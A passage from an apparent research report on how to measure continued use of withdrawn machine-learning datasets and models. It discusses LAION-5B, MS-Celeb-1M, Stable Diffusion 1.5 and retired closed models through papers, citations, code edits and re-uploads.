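Name searches can also miss uses of a withdrawn dataset. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, and found no machine-learning system that used them. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. They had started from the types of model people commonly trained on the data, which seems a much better way to search.

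Peng and colleagues suspect that unclear withdrawals contributed to continued use. Microsoft told the press that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and neither dataset's creators asked people to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did ask people to stop using it and delete their copies. The study didn't count later uses of Tiny Images, so it can't show whether the request reduced use.

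### LAION-5B after its 2023 withdrawal

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. The non-profit LAION took it offline on 19 December 2023, according to LAION (2024), after a Stanford researcher found that some links led to images of child sexual abuse. We found no count of its use after that date, but individual papers show the difficulties of making one.

Counting papers by publication date can misclassify researchers who changed datasets in response to a withdrawal as continuing users. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) used LAION data before the removal. The paper acknowledged the problem, and its authors chose a different dataset for further work, but such a count would include them among those who went on using LAION-5B.

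The cleaned successor also causes confusion. LAION released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links, or roughly one in 2.5 million. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses this version to build a new set of captioned images. A search for "LAION-5B" would find that paper, even though its images came from the replacement that LAION wanted people to use.

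Other papers depend on the withdrawn data without citing it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B, so anyone who generates images with those versions is using LAION-5B indirectly. The same is true of MS-Celeb-1M and the models trained on it. Whether to count indirect use depends on the reason for the withdrawal. Copies of the links are the main concern for anyone who wants the illegal images out of circulation, but the models also matter to people who object to training on those images.

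### Separating publication delay from continued use

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a paper from 2020 could rest on research begun before the withdrawal. Its authors may not have heard about the withdrawal, or the paper may already have been under review.

Closed models make this delay measurable, because normally nobody can run one after its provider shuts it down. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most used language models. It found 898 mentions of since-retired models, and 256 of these (28.5%) were in papers published after the retirement. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic retired in October 2025, the share was 33%. Unless another company was still hosting the models, those authors must have run them before the shutdown.

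If a third of the papers that use an open-weight model appear after its withdrawal, publication delay alone could explain that share. The timing of the papers is more informative. Suppose that for every 100 papers published before a closed model's retirement, 30 appear in the first year afterwards and 5 in the second. If a withdrawn open-weight model also has 100 earlier papers, but 50 in the first year after withdrawal and 40 in the second, delay would account for about 30 and 5 of these. The other 20 and 35 probably rest on work done after the withdrawal. Even these papers wouldn't show that anyone newly acquired the model, because the authors could have saved it years earlier.

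Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Wolfrath and colleagues have 1,089 mentions of open-weight models in their data, but treat all these models as having no retirement date.

Citing a model or dataset also doesn't necessarily mean using it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of retracted scientific papers and found 397 of them in a citation index. Other works had cited 212 of these (53%) at least a year after the retraction. The study's attempt to determine how the citing works used the retracted papers failed its own accuracy check. One retracted paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, while the median was one, so an average from a few famous withdrawals could be very misleading. For models, someone has to read a paper's methods section to tell whether it used the model in an experiment or only mentioned it.

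### Code that names a deleted repository

A withdrawal can break code within days, because many programs load a model by its repository name. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, some users of Hugging Face's Diffusers library could no longer load models they already had on their disks. Nair, one of the library's developers, explained that Diffusers looked up the settings for these single-file models in Runway's repository. Loading failed unless the user had that repository cached. The developers changed the default repository two days after the deletion.

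Error reports like these show that software depended on the repository, but not that the users had lost the weights. Here, the users had the weights and lacked only the settings.

Edits to code are better evidence of what people did after a withdrawal. In *Change model repo id*, a Hugging Face employee replaced the address of Runway's repository in a demonstration program with the address of a re-upload, which identifies the replacement. On the page of another model that depended on Stable Diffusion 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned users that the original was gone and told them to use something else, which only shows that somebody had noticed the problem.

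Code that nobody has edited since a model's withdrawal is much harder to interpret. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) report in *Model Namespace Reuse* that thousands of open-source projects contain the names of models whose publishers have deleted their accounts. Some of these projects may run on saved copies, and others may be abandoned.

Obsolete model names can stay in code even after the model has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined GitHub changes that moved programs away from retired closed models and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Only 27% of these late changes came within a month of the shutdown. Developers who use an open-weight model have even less reason to hurry, because a saved copy keeps working. Kim's data cover only programs that were eventually updated, so the typical obsolete name probably lasts longer than these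 figures suggest.

A large search of GitHub could count the projects that name a withdrawn model. The existing method comes from *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), which analysed the commands that programs use to load models and so avoided counting names that appear only in comments. It linked 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models after dropping every name that did not match a model then on Hugging Face. That filter is sensible for a study of licences, but it removes every deleted model. Checking the names against an old version of hub-stats instead would keep the deleted models and still exclude most typing errors.

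### Papers that use Stable Diffusion 1.5

Researchers were still using Stable Diffusion 1.5 long after Runway withdrew it, though their papers vary in how much they reveal about the copy.

| Paper | Source given for the model | Time since the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| *FoR-SALE* | A re-upload | About a year |
| *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation* | Runway's deleted repository, and a separate file | Over 16 months |
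| *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* | A local file | Over two years |

The clearest evidence comes from *FoR-SALE* (2025), which compares its image-editing method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gives the address of a re-upload. Its authors were evidently using a surviving copy, but they may have downloaded it before the withdrawal. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) lists two unofficial repositories with the model's name. One is dated September 2024, just after the withdrawal, and the other March 2024, almost six months before it.

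*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) generated images in two ways and names Runway's repository as the source for one of them. Its authors may have had a saved copy, run the experiment before August 2024, or used a re-upload and cited it under the well-known name.

*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a local file called "sd15.safetensors". Participants in the study looked for faults in image-generation workflows, and the workflow that used this file still ran and produced an image. The filename does not show where the file came from.

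Authors could remove most of this uncertainty by reporting the file's hash and download date. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving a model's weights alongside the paper when a task must remain reproducible for a long time. That would be good for science, but each archive would add another copy that the developer could not withdraw.

### Where datasets and models differ

The most useful lesson from the dataset studies is to search for derived versions as well as the original. The derived dataset DukeMTMC-ReID kept DukeMTMC in use, much as re-uploads and fine-tunes can keep a withdrawn model in use. Adapters differ because they contain none of the base model's weights, but running one requires a copy of the base, so a paper that reports running an adapter is also evidence that the base was used.

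LAION-5B consists of links to images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that the images may no longer exist at those addresses, so nobody can count on reproducing the full dataset. A saved list of links therefore becomes less useful over time. Saved model weights stay complete, as do saved copies of the DukeMTMC videos, so LAION-5B is a poor guide to how long saved models remain usable.

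LAION could also remove the links it had identified and publish the rest. A developer can't fix a model this way, because an unwanted ability isn't stored in one place. A cleaned dataset is thus a closer substitute for the original than a retrained model usually is, and people who depend on a model's exact behaviour have more reason to keep the old version.

Papers also represent some users far better than others. Researchers who develop recognition software publish so that others can compare results, but companies rarely announce which models their products use. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B had substantial use in training commercial models, although its creators had advised against deploying systems without careful checks. Peng and colleagues caution that most of their analysis leaves out use beyond published research. This omission matters most when a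 platform removes a model because of abuse. The people who used Civitai's models to make sexual images of women had no reason to write papers about it, so a literature search could find nothing even if all of them still had their copies.
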